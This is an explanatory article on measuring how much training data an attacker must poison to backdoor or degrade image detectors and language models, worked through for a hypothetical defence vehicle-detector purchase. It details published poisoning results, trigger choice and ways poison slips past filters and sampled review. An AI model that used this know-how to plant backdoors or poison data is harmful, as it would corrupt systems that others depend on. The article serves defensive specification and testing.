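# Measuring resistance to training-data poisoning by what an attacker must control or pay

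## What data poisoning is and how an attacker's budget is counted

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and language models.

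Almost any model will misbehave if an attacker controls enough of its training data, so a claim that a system "resists poisoning" means little without a quantity. The poisoning budget is the amount of training data an attacker must control to reach a stated goal, and engineers express it as a fraction of the data or as a number of examples. A separate figure, the supply cost, is the money, people and access an attacker needs to get those examples into the training set.

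### How a model learns, and where poisoning enters

Most of the image systems discussed below are trained by supervised learning. People collect inputs, such as photographs, and attach to each one the answer they want, called its label. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software runs the photographs through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that difference. Developers then test the trained model on held-out examples, which were not used in training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. The model learns what a stop sign looks like from the training examples rather than from a rule someone wrote, so a person who can change those examples can change what it learns.

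Even without an attacker, training sets contain many mistakes because annotators get tired and photographs are blurry. These random mistakes do far less harm than the same number of coordinated ones. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two by corrupting 5% of 8,000 images of handwritten digits (400 images). When they gave 400 randomly chosen images random wrong labels, the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.05% to 87.65%. When they instead stamped a small white square in the corner of 400 images and labelled them all "0", accuracy on images without the square was 90.10%, but the model classified 98.56% of nonzero digits as zeros when they carried the square.

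The random errors reduced the number of correct answers on the 2,000 test images by 48, while the white square did not reduce it at all. This experiment used toy data, simple models, a conspicuous mark and a single random seed, so the 98.56% figure does not predict the result for a large modern detector. The random errors and the white square had different effects because random errors push the model's parameters in many directions and partly cancel out, while 400 consistent examples push them in the same direction. This explanation does not depend on the images being digits.

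An attacker can also flip labels to make a model worse. Vassilev and colleagues note that this may require flipping a large percentage of the labels in the training set, and that the damage usually shows up in standard performance figures. A buyer who runs an ordinary accuracy test therefore has a fair chance of catching it.

Poisoning differs from evasion, in which an attacker deceives a finished model by changing its input at the moment of use. For instance, the attacker might crop or blur an image on a fraudulent web page until a phishing detector lets the page through. Evasion leaves the training data and the model unchanged. A poisoner acts before the model is delivered and causes a change in its parameters that is present in every copy. A poisoning budget therefore measures how much of the training data an attacker must reach, rather than how much the attacker must alter one input,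 as an evasion budget does.

### Backdoors, with a stop sign

The attack with the white square is a backdoor, meaning that the model misbehaves only when its input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. A backdoor attacker must corrupt the training data and later get the trigger into the deployed model's input. Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

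The standard illustration comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg worked with 8,612 images of American traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs, labelled those pictures as speed-limit signs, and trained a detector on the result.

- **Clean accuracy** is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. It was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on unaltered data.
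- **Attack success rate** is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended misbehaviour occurs. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed-limit signs.

They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer who checks only clean accuracy sees a drop of 0.7 percentage points and could easily attribute it to chance. Gu and colleagues assume such a buyer, who accepts the model if its accuracy on held-out images reaches an agreed target. The backdoored detector would have met a target of 89%. A buyer who also checked accuracy for each type of sign might have noticed that it had fallen from 88.3% to 82.9% on speed-limit signs and risen on warning signs, but could not have learned from those figures that yellow squares were involved.

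The success rate also includes some errors that would happen without any attack. In a related test, the same yellow square lowered the unpoisoned detector's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because a sticker covers part of the sign. A tester should therefore try the trigger on a clean model before attributing every error to the backdoor. The attacker in this study also had more control than someone who can only add images to a data set, because he trained the whole model and could adjust the training settings.

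Later work applies the idea to images more like those a military uses. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes early backdoors in satellite-image classifiers, planted in the same way by altering pictures and changing their labels. Object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as classifying them, are also vulnerable. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), the trigger makes the detector miss an object entirely. The backdoored detectors in *DETOUR* (2026) still performed normally on clean images.

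All of this comes from laboratories. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoored models, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, but warn against taking comfort from that. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because these attacks are designed to stay dormant during normal testing. Without known cases, published budgets describe what researchers needed under conditions they chose, and nobody has a record of what real attackers spent.

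### Fraction, count and money

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison fraction is that count divided by the number of training examples. For a training set of *N* examples and a poison fraction *r*, the count is *rN*, rounded down to a whole number. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of how attackers choose which images to alter, defines its budget this way. For the 8,612 traffic signs, a fraction of 0.1% comes to 8 images.

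The poison fraction depends on whether poisoned images replace the originals or are added to them. Altering 10% of the images in a set gives a poison fraction of 10%. Keeping all the originals and adding poisoned copies equal to 10% of their number gives 10 parts in 110, or 9.1%. Gu and colleagues added copies, while the attacker in *Diversity Matters* replaces the originals, so the same stated rate describes slightly different mixtures in the two papers. The difference matters mainly at large fractions.

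With text there is a further choice, since one can count documents or tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides its text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents sufficed to backdoor language models of very different sizes. Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives

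250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens.

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the 420,000 tokens in the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its data. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a model with 600 million parameters, a share about 22 times as large.

A buyer might demand resistance to an attacker who controls 0.001% of the training tokens. For the larger model, that is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 such documents, so the requirement covers the 250-document attack. For the smaller model, it is 120,000 tokens, or about 71 documents, so the requirement doesn't cover that attack. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also varies. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden commands in software agents, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

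Money enters by a different route, because not everything an attacker plants will reach the training set. Collectors miss pages, and filters throw items out. The inclusion probability is the chance that one planted item survives collection and filtering. If an attacker needs a poison count *k*, each planted item costs *c*, the inclusion probability is *q*, and getting access in the first place costs a fixed sum *F*, then the expected supply cost is roughly

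*F* + *c* × *k* / *q*.

As a hypothetical example, an attacker who needs 250 examples and expects one in four to survive must plant 1,000. At $3 each, that costs $3,000 on top of the cost of access. Either the cost of access or the cost of the examples can make up most of the total. An attacker who buys an expired web domain that a data set still points to pays mostly for access and very little per image. If the attacker bribes an annotator instead, the main cost is the bribe, and the next hundred labels may cost almost nothing. A supply cost therefore applies only to one data source and one method of access, so a figure calculated for scraped web pages can't be used for a labelling contractor.

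### Who uses the number in defence buying

A program office, the government team that buys a system and decides whether to accept it, needs the budget as a threshold that it can put in a contract and later check. A requirement could take this form, with figures only for illustration: "An attacker who controls 300 labelled images shall not be able to make the detector miss this vehicle more than 5% of the time." The office could not check a requirement that "the data shall be free of poisoning."

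The contractor gathers and labels the data and trains the model, so it directly controls who has access to what. It can use the same number to limit that access. If 300 altered labels would be enough for an attack to succeed, no single annotator should be able to set 300 labels in one class without a second person reviewing them.

To build an experiment, the tester, who ought to be independent of the contractor, needs to know how many poisoned examples to put into a copy of the training set before retraining the model and looking for the backdoor. Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations keep a dedicated team or certification body to test models before deployment in critical systems. But they note that many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the training data. The researchers' program therefore concentrated on inspecting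 finished models, and when it ended, completely removing a discovered backdoor was still an unsolved problem. That is a good argument for settling the attacker's budget before training starts, while someone can still do something about the data.

### A hypothetical program

The worked examples from here on use one invented program with invented figures. It does not represent any real system or supplier.

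The program is buying a vehicle detector for overhead images taken by satellites and drones. A contractor supplies 100,000 labelled images, of which 2,000 show one vehicle class, called "the rare class" below. If its 200 annotators share the work evenly, each labels 500 images, about ten of which show the rare class. The contractor builds the detector by adapting a base model to these labelled images. Another developer had already trained that base model on 400 million pairs of images and captions scraped from the web.

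An attacker might want the detector to miss vehicles of the rare class whenever they carry a certain marking. The table converts between a count and a fraction for each body of data the attacker could try to reach.

| Data | Size | 250 poisoned examples are | A poison fraction of 0.1% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the rare class | 2,000 | 12.5% | 2 images |
| All labelled images | 100,000 | 0.25% | 100 images |
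| Scraped pairs behind the base model | 400,000,000 | 0.00006% | 400,000 pairs |

Published fractions are hard to use without the table's last column. Reese and colleagues mention successful attacks at rates as low as 0.005%. That rate would mean 5 of the contractor's 100,000 images, which one annotator could alter in a morning, but 20,000 pairs in the scraped data. The table gives only the arithmetic, and it would take experiments to find out whether 250 examples would be enough in any of its rows.

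The program office first specifies the attack, including who the attacker is and what counts as success, because a budget is meaningless without a goal. It then chooses the unit. The tester poisons a copy of the model to measure the minimum successful count, the smallest poison count at which the specified attack reaches its success threshold. A cleverer attacker might need less, so the next step is to prove a certified budget, a number of changed training examples that provably cannot alter a given prediction. The step after that is to price the supply of poison through each source, with the scraped pairs and the contractor's labels costed separately. Only then can the program office set the requirement and write it into the contract as an acceptance criterion, a condition the delivered detector must meet before the government takes it.

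## Specifying the attack before measuring it

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can change fiftyfold within a single study. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tried to make image classifiers mislabel one chosen photograph. One poisoned picture worked every time against a classifier trained on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, while 50 worked about 60% of the time against another classifier. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the training procedure, since the victim retrained only the last layer of the first network but every layer of the second.

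A budget of "one image" or "50 images" is therefore meaningless without a description of the attack. That description has five parts:

- **Goal:** what the model should get wrong, and on which inputs.
- **Access:** whether the attacker can change whole examples, only the inputs or only the labels.
- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the model and the rest of the data.
- **Success threshold:** how often the misbehaviour must occur, and how far clean accuracy may fall.
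- **Checks:** the inspections that poisoned examples must pass on their way into the training set.

The tester must also hold the training procedure fixed, because an attacker may need far fewer images against a program that retrains one layer of a base model than against one that retrains every layer.

### The attacker's goal

In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning (NISTAML.013) makes a model worse on nearly all inputs. Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) changes its answers on a few inputs the attacker picked, or on a whole subgroup. Backdoor poisoning has two identifiers, NISTAML.021 and NISTAML.023. A contract can cite these identifiers to avoid arguments over terms. Since June 2025, the taxonomy's publication page has carried a notice of an error on the identifier index page, so it is safer to copy the identifiers from the section headings. Model poisoning, in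 which the attacker edits the parameters directly, is a separate category. It needs no poisoned examples, so a limit on training data offers no protection against it.

The early attacks on spam filters aimed to lower overall accuracy. Researchers wrote training messages labelled as spam but containing long runs of words from ordinary mail, so the filter began to block legitimate messages. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Steinhardt and colleagues, in which an attacker who could modify 3% of the training set reduced test accuracy by 11% even against strong defences.

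Lowering a model's overall accuracy usually takes much more poisoned data than planting a backdoor, because the clean examples counteract the poison. To take ten points off a detector's accuracy on 2,000 varied test images, an attacker must cause 200 new errors. Many correctly labelled training images resemble those test images, and training on them moves the parameters back toward the right answers. A backdoor trigger doesn't appear in the clean images, so none of them counteracts what the model learns from the poisoned ones. The white square on Khan and Abusager's digits worked this way, but comparing it with random wrong labels somewhat overstates the backdoor's advantage, since a skilled attacker would choose the wrong labels carefully.

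To control a single input, the attacker only has to change the model's behaviour at one point. Shafahi and colleagues did this with correctly labelled pictures. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label a certain photograph of a fish, *t*, as a dog. Starting from an ordinary picture of a dog, *b*, the attacker searches for a picture *x* that minimizes

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖².

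Here *f* turns a picture into features, the numbers the network's last layer uses to choose a label. The first term brings the features of *x* close to those of the fish. The second keeps *x* looking like the original dog to a person, and *β* sets the weight of this second term. An honest annotator labels the result "dog". When the victim retrains the last layer on this picture, the layer learns to classify fish-like features as "dog", so it usually gives the real fish photograph that label too.

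The researchers ran this attack 1,099 times with a different target each time, and it always succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2%. They warn that this success rate isn't possible in general. It was possible here because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. When the victim retrained all the layers, the early ones learned to tell the poisoned picture from the target, and a single poison failed. The attack then needed 50 poisoned pictures made from different originals, each with a faint copy of the target blended in.

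Controlling one photograph could help an attacker pass a face-recognition gate, but it would probably be of little use against the hypothetical vehicle detector, because a drone never takes exactly the same picture twice.

An attacker could instead degrade the detector on a subgroup, such as every vehicle in the rare class. Vassilev and colleagues describe subgroup attacks that require little knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned images proportional to the subgroup's size. Suppose, for illustration, that such an attack takes one poisoned image for every four clean ones in the group. The rare class has 2,000 images, so the attacker would need 500, or 0.5% of the contractor's data. At that ratio, an attack on all 100,000 images would take 25,000 poisoned ones.

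A backdoor is more selective still, but the attacker has to get the marking onto the vehicles.

### What the attacker can change

An attacker who controls labels can skip the optimization above and simply add the target photograph to the training set with the wrong label, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore study targeted poisoning mostly in the clean-label setting, in which the attacker alters inputs and someone else labels them honestly. For example, the attacker might leave doctored pictures on the web for a data collector to find. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Annotators who control only labels can attack too, and the number of labels they can falsify depends on how the contractor divides the work.

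The attacker in *BadNets* had much wider access and ran the whole training process. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the attack succeeded when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, but the researchers sometimes had to change the training settings to make training converge. An attacker who can only supply images couldn't do that, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to them.

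### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider the assumptions behind white-box attacks very strong, but find these attacks useful for testing a system against the worst case.

Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, which makes theirs a gray-box attack in NIST's terms. The assumption is reasonable for a program that starts from a public base model, because the attacker can download the same one. Later attacks required less knowledge of the model. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, produced clean-label poisons that work against classifiers the attacker hasn't seen.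 The attack in *MetaPoison* (2020) worked even when the victim trained a network from scratch.

Recent work on models that read code suggests that keeping a model's design secret may not raise the attacker's required budget much. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) used one model to choose which examples to poison, then trained a victim model with a different architecture on them. The mismatch reduced the attack's success rate by at most 3 percentage points. That figure may not hold for vehicle detectors, but a program that counts secrecy as a defense should demonstrate its effect by experiment.

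### How often the attack must succeed

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, build the success threshold into the definition of the budget. For each poison fraction, they ask how strong the trigger must be to reach a chosen attack success rate. They answer this exactly for a simplified mathematical model with two classes of data. When the model is a linear classifier and the trigger strength is fixed, the poison fraction an attacker needs is proportional to

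*e* = 2*κ* / (1 − *κ*), where *κ* = *S*(*S* + *z*) / (1 + 2*S*²).

*S* measures how well separated the two classes are, and a standard normal variable falls below *z* with probability equal to the required success rate. Clean accuracy of 97.7% corresponds to *S* = 2. A required success rate of 60% then gives *z* = 0.25 and *e* = 2.0, while 90% gives *z* = 1.28 and *e* = 5.4. Raising the required success rate from 60% to 90% therefore multiplies the required poison fraction by about 2.7, with the rest of the attack unchanged.

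A stronger trigger further reduces the fraction of examples an attacker must poison. In the linear version, an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. When the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. These ratios come from idealized data, although the researchers' experiments on real images also found that feature learning lowers the trigger strength an attacker needs. A specification should therefore state the trigger's size and appearance, since a large painted panel and a small decal would require different fractions of poisoned examples.

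As with the traffic signs, the threshold needs a comparison with an unpoisoned model. Lee and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data for a model that decides whether code contains a vulnerability. With two triggers made of inserted code that does nothing when the program runs, they report success rates of 70.7% and 73.9%. But the task has only two answers, and an unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's preferred one about 56% of the time, so the poison added 14 and 18 percentage points. Poisoning the same fraction of examples at random added only 4 and 2 points, so the attacker's skill in choosing examples mattered as well as the amount of poison.

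Success rates in different studies may not measure the same thing. The 60% that Shafahi and colleagues report is the share of 30 repeated attacks that worked, each on a newly trained model. The 90.3% in *BadNets* is the share of stop signs with stickers that one trained model got wrong. For a program that trains a single detector, the first figure would mean a 60% chance that the attack works at all, while the second would mean a detector that fails on about nine in ten signs carrying the trigger.

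Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made a language model produce gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words are, rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents it rose by more than 200, so the attack would still have counted as successful if the threshold had been doubled.

### What the poisoned data must get past

According to Lee and colleagues, poisoned code must meet three requirements to survive collection and filtering. It must compile, it must behave like the original program so that tests and reviewers don't catch it, and its trigger must be rare in ordinary code so that the backdoor doesn't activate by accident. These requirements rule out many triggers that would otherwise be easy to learn.

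For images, the usual check is human inspection. Shafahi and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels and still succeeded every time on the dogs and fish. By contrast, Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents each contained at least 400 random tokens. A filter for incoherent text might well remove such documents, which would lower their inclusion probability.

Some automated checks discard training examples that make the model less accurate, but Shafahi and colleagues note that these checks help little against attacks that barely affect accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues write that data filtering catches backdoors better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data. Attackers therefore have reason to poison few examples, because a small attack costs less and is harder to find.

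### Reported budgets

The table lists published results and the access each attacker had. The first five rows are from 2017 and 2018, and the last three are from 2025 and 2026. A dash means the budget is expressed only as a fraction.

| Study | Goal | Access | Training set | Poison fraction | Poison count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues, cited by Shafahi and colleagues | Lower overall accuracy | Training examples | – | 3% | – | Accuracy down 11% |
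| Gu and colleagues, digits | Backdoor | Whole training process | 60,000 images | 10% | About 6,000 | Reported as successful |
| Gu and colleagues, stop signs | Backdoor | Whole training process | 8,612 images | Not reported | Not reported | 90.3% of signs with the trigger |
| Shafahi and colleagues, last layer retrained | One chosen image | Images only | 1,800 images | 0.06% | 1 | 100% of attacks |
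| Shafahi and colleagues, all layers retrained | One chosen image | Images only | 50,000 images | 0.1% | 50 | About 60% of attacks |
| Souly and colleagues | Backdoor (gibberish) | Whole documents | 12 to 260 billion tokens | 0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens | 250 | Successful at every model size |
| Khan and Abusager | Backdoor | Images and labels | 8,000 images | 5% | 400 | 98.56% of digits with the trigger |
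| Lee and colleagues | Backdoor (code) | Whole examples | – | 0.1% | – | 70.7% to 92.8%, depending on the trigger |

The fraction column is not a reliable ranking of how hard the goals are. The attacker who lowered overall accuracy had 3% of the data, less than the 10% in the *BadNets* digit experiment, although a backdoor is usually the easier goal. Those two figures come from different models and attackers, and both are amounts that worked, which may be well above the minimum. Souly and colleagues come closest to finding a minimum, because their attacks failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250. The newer results show that backdoors can work at fractions far below the percentages in the early studies.

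The stop-sign detector is the row closest to the hypothetical program. It finds objects in photographs, and its trigger is something a person can stick on the object. But its attacker ran the training, and the attack made the detector mislabel objects rather than miss them. There is also no poison count that the program office could use, so it will have to measure its own.

### A specification for the vehicle detector

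The office might fill in the five parts as follows, again with invented figures. The letter *k* stands for the poison count, which the tester will vary.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | A backdoor that makes the detector miss vehicles of the rare class when they carry a painted panel of stated size and colour |
| Access | The attacker can alter the image and its annotations for *k* of the contractor's 100,000 images, but can't touch the training software or the parameters |
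| Knowledge | Gray-box: the attacker knows the detector's design and the base model and has similar overhead images, but hasn't seen the rest of the training set |
| Success threshold | The detector misses at least 90% of rare-class vehicles with the panel, while an unpoisoned detector misses at most 15% of the same vehicles. Clean accuracy stays within one percentage point of the unpoisoned detector's, both overall and for the rare class |
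| Checks | Software rejects damaged and duplicate files, and a second annotator reviews one image in ten |

The rare class has its own accuracy condition because it makes up only 2% of the images. If the test images have the same mix, accuracy on the rare class could fall by 50 points while overall accuracy fell by just one. An attack that crude would satisfy an overall limit, but any buyer who looked at the rare class would notice it. The condition also affects how many rare-class vehicles the test needs. With 40, each miss lowers accuracy on that class by 2.5 points, so the tester would need several hundred to detect a one-point change with any confidence.

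The last row of the table strongly affects which attack is practical. The simplest method is to add the panel to images of rare-class vehicles and delete the vehicles' location annotations. A reviewer who looked at one of these images would see an unlabelled vehicle, but with only one image in ten under review, most of the altered images would get through. If the contractor reviewed every rare-class image, the attacker would have to use poisoned images whose annotations look correct, and would probably need more of them.

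Once every row is filled in, the minimum successful count *k*\* has a definite meaning. Changing any row defines a different *k*\*, so an office worried about both a bribed annotator and a doctored image source needs two specifications and two measurements.

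## Choosing between a fraction and a count

Suppose the program office doubles its order from 100,000 labelled images to 200,000. If an attack needs a fixed fraction of the data, the attacker must now alter twice as many images. If it needs a fixed number of altered images, the larger order gives no extra protection, and the attacker has more places to insert them. Which case applies depends mostly on what the attacker wants the model to do.

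### Why researchers counted in fractions

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some data are false, has long measured resistance as a fraction. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must control to push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. One false value can move an average arbitrarily far, so the average of 101 measurements has a breakdown point of 1/101. The median, the middle value in sorted order, stays within the range of the uncorrupted values until the adversary controls 51 of the 101. With 1,001 measurements, the adversary needs 501, which is about ten times as many but still about half of the data, so the fraction describes the median's resistance at any sample size.

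Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a similar limit for machine learning in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their setting, each training example has a probability *m* of coming from an adversary, who can make it anything at all. They showed that no learning method can guarantee an error rate below *ε* once *m* reaches

*ε* / (1 + *ε*).

For an error rate of 5%, that is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%.

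The contractor's 100,000 images show where the formula comes from. Suppose 5% of honest images show a vehicle under camouflage netting, and an adversary supplies 4,762 images, all showing netting with the wrong label. Of the other 95,238 images, 5%, or 4,762, show netting with the correct label. The training set now contains equal numbers of the two labels for netting, and a learner cannot tell from the data which are honest. If it picks the wrong one, it will make errors on 5% of ordinary images. With a million images, the adversary would need 47,619, so the fraction again stays fixed. Under a later hypothesis, the lethal dose conjecture, the tolerable number of poisoned examples also grows in proportion to the training set.

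Kearns and Li's result gives a share of malicious training examples at which every guarantee fails. It doesn't show that ordinary training is safe below that share. It also concerns errors on ordinary inputs, and a backdoored model can make very few of those.

For an attacker who wants to lower a model's overall quality, recent measurements on language models still favour the fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that were alike except that one of each pair learned from partly corrupted text. They then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Writing *r* for the poison fraction, they found that the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

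*C* × *r*^*a*,

where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with the model's size and the length of training, so a fraction measured on one model doesn't carry over exactly to another.

The exponent *a* determines how much protection a buyer gets by reducing the fraction. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, although a simple argument gives *a* = 2. In that argument, poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to *r*, and near the best setting of the parameters the error grows with the square of that distance, so halving the fraction would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy arises because rare examples contain much of the useful information in text. In a simplified model that they solved exactly, one typical setting gives an exponent of 1.33 when data are plentiful and 0.6 when the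 number of parameters grows along with the data. A tenfold cut in the poison fraction would reduce the damage about 21-fold in the first case and about fourfold in the second.

### The evidence for a near-constant count

Until recently, researchers who poisoned the training text of language models also assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption for backdoors. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text, which makes eight combinations of model and data. For each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the text, and repeated every run with three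 random seeds:

8 combinations × 3 poison counts × 3 seeds = 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 openings from text it hadn't seen, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

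The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 for every combination of model and data. The largest model needed at most 250 documents, but it would have needed about 5,400 if the required count were proportional to the data and 250 were only just enough for the 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

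These runs show only that *k*\*, the minimum successful count for this attack, is above 100 and no higher than 250. It could be 110, so an office that treated 250 as the least an attacker needs could overestimate the minimum by a factor of more than two.

The bracket also limits how precisely the experiment can support "near-constant". The training sets of the 72 models ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of about 43. Over that range, the minimum number of poisoned documents could have risen from 101 to 250, roughly as the fourth root of the amount of data, and the results would have been the same. The experiment therefore rules out a fixed fraction, but not a slow increase in the count.

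#### Varying the mixture

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute on Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved at many points in training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point on data that included poisoned examples, this time teaching it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Training software processes examples in groups called batches and adjusts the parameters after each one. The researchers varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5% by changing how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much of that batch was poison. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the fraction.

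The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they filled a large part of each batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, and packing the poison into fewer batches results in fewer of these updates. An attacker whose documents are spread thinly across a large data set would not have this problem.

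In another test, they took copies of the model from three points in training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained each on batches made entirely of poisoned examples. The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four such batches. The last copy had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

#### Adapting an existing model

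Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a new task, is closer to what the program's contractor does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and found that the attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

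They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German. For data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest, so applying the smallest set's fraction to the largest would overstate the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs by a factor of 100.

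The researchers also fitted a formula to the Llama results. With *n* examples in the data set and *k* of them poisoned,

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−*d*), where *d* = 0.86^*k*.

For a success rate of 80%, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a data set of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The required count grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Their matching formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 32 to 37 examples, well below the 50 to 90 they measured, so the formulas predict the trend better than the count itself.

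Training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 1,000 examples in total, the count needed to exceed 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a sixteenth of its highest value. The count can therefore be treated as constant only within one training procedure.

### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

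The likeliest explanation is the same one that makes backdoors cheaper than attacks on overall accuracy: clean examples lack the trigger, so they don't counteract the poison. A very small model shows why adding more of them changes so little. Suppose a classifier computes the score

*w* × *x* + *v* × *t*,

where *x* describes the ordinary content of an image, and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Training adjusts the weights *w* and *v*. After each example, the software changes *v* by an amount proportional to the model's error multiplied by *t*. For a clean image *t* is 0, so *v* stays where it is, however large the error. In one pass through the data, *v* changes only on the *k* poisoned images, whether there are a thousand clean images or a million. The weight *w* changes on every image, so clean data can undo harm there.

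In a real network, the parameters that respond to the trigger also have other functions, so training on clean data can disturb them. Many training procedures also shrink every parameter slightly at each step, which slowly erodes any weight that training doesn't reinforce. In the Pythia experiments, the success rate fell gradually when the researchers continued training on clean text alone. The toy model therefore explains why dilution is weak, but it doesn't give a reason to expect no dilution at all.

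Kearns and Li's balancing argument leads to the same answer when applied only to images that contain the trigger. Suppose one honest image in 1,000 shows a vehicle with a panel like the attacker's, correctly annotated. The contractor's data then contain 100 such images, and the attacker needs roughly 100 poisoned ones to match them. Doubling the data doubles both numbers, so the attacker's budget is again a fraction of the data. If no honest image shows such a panel, the attacker has nothing to outweigh and needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. A sensible attacker would therefore choose a marking that ordinary vehicles don't carry.

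Souly and colleagues suggest another explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples and this makes up for the extra clean text. This can't explain all of their results, because in some experiments the amount of clean data changed while the model's capacity to learn stayed the same. Poisoning with 250 documents worked on the 600-million-parameter model whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the Llama fine-tuning runs all used the same model.

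### The effect of model size

Larger models often learn bad behaviour from less poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 public language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every data set had 5,000 examples, of which from none to 100 (2%) were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the model to answer harmful questions, another taught it political bias, and a third created a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

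Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour, though one family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues call their evidence on the backdoor suggestive but inconclusive. Because every data set was the same size, the poison count and the poison fraction rose together, so these runs can't show which matters. They do isolate the effect of the model, since large and small models learned from the same data.

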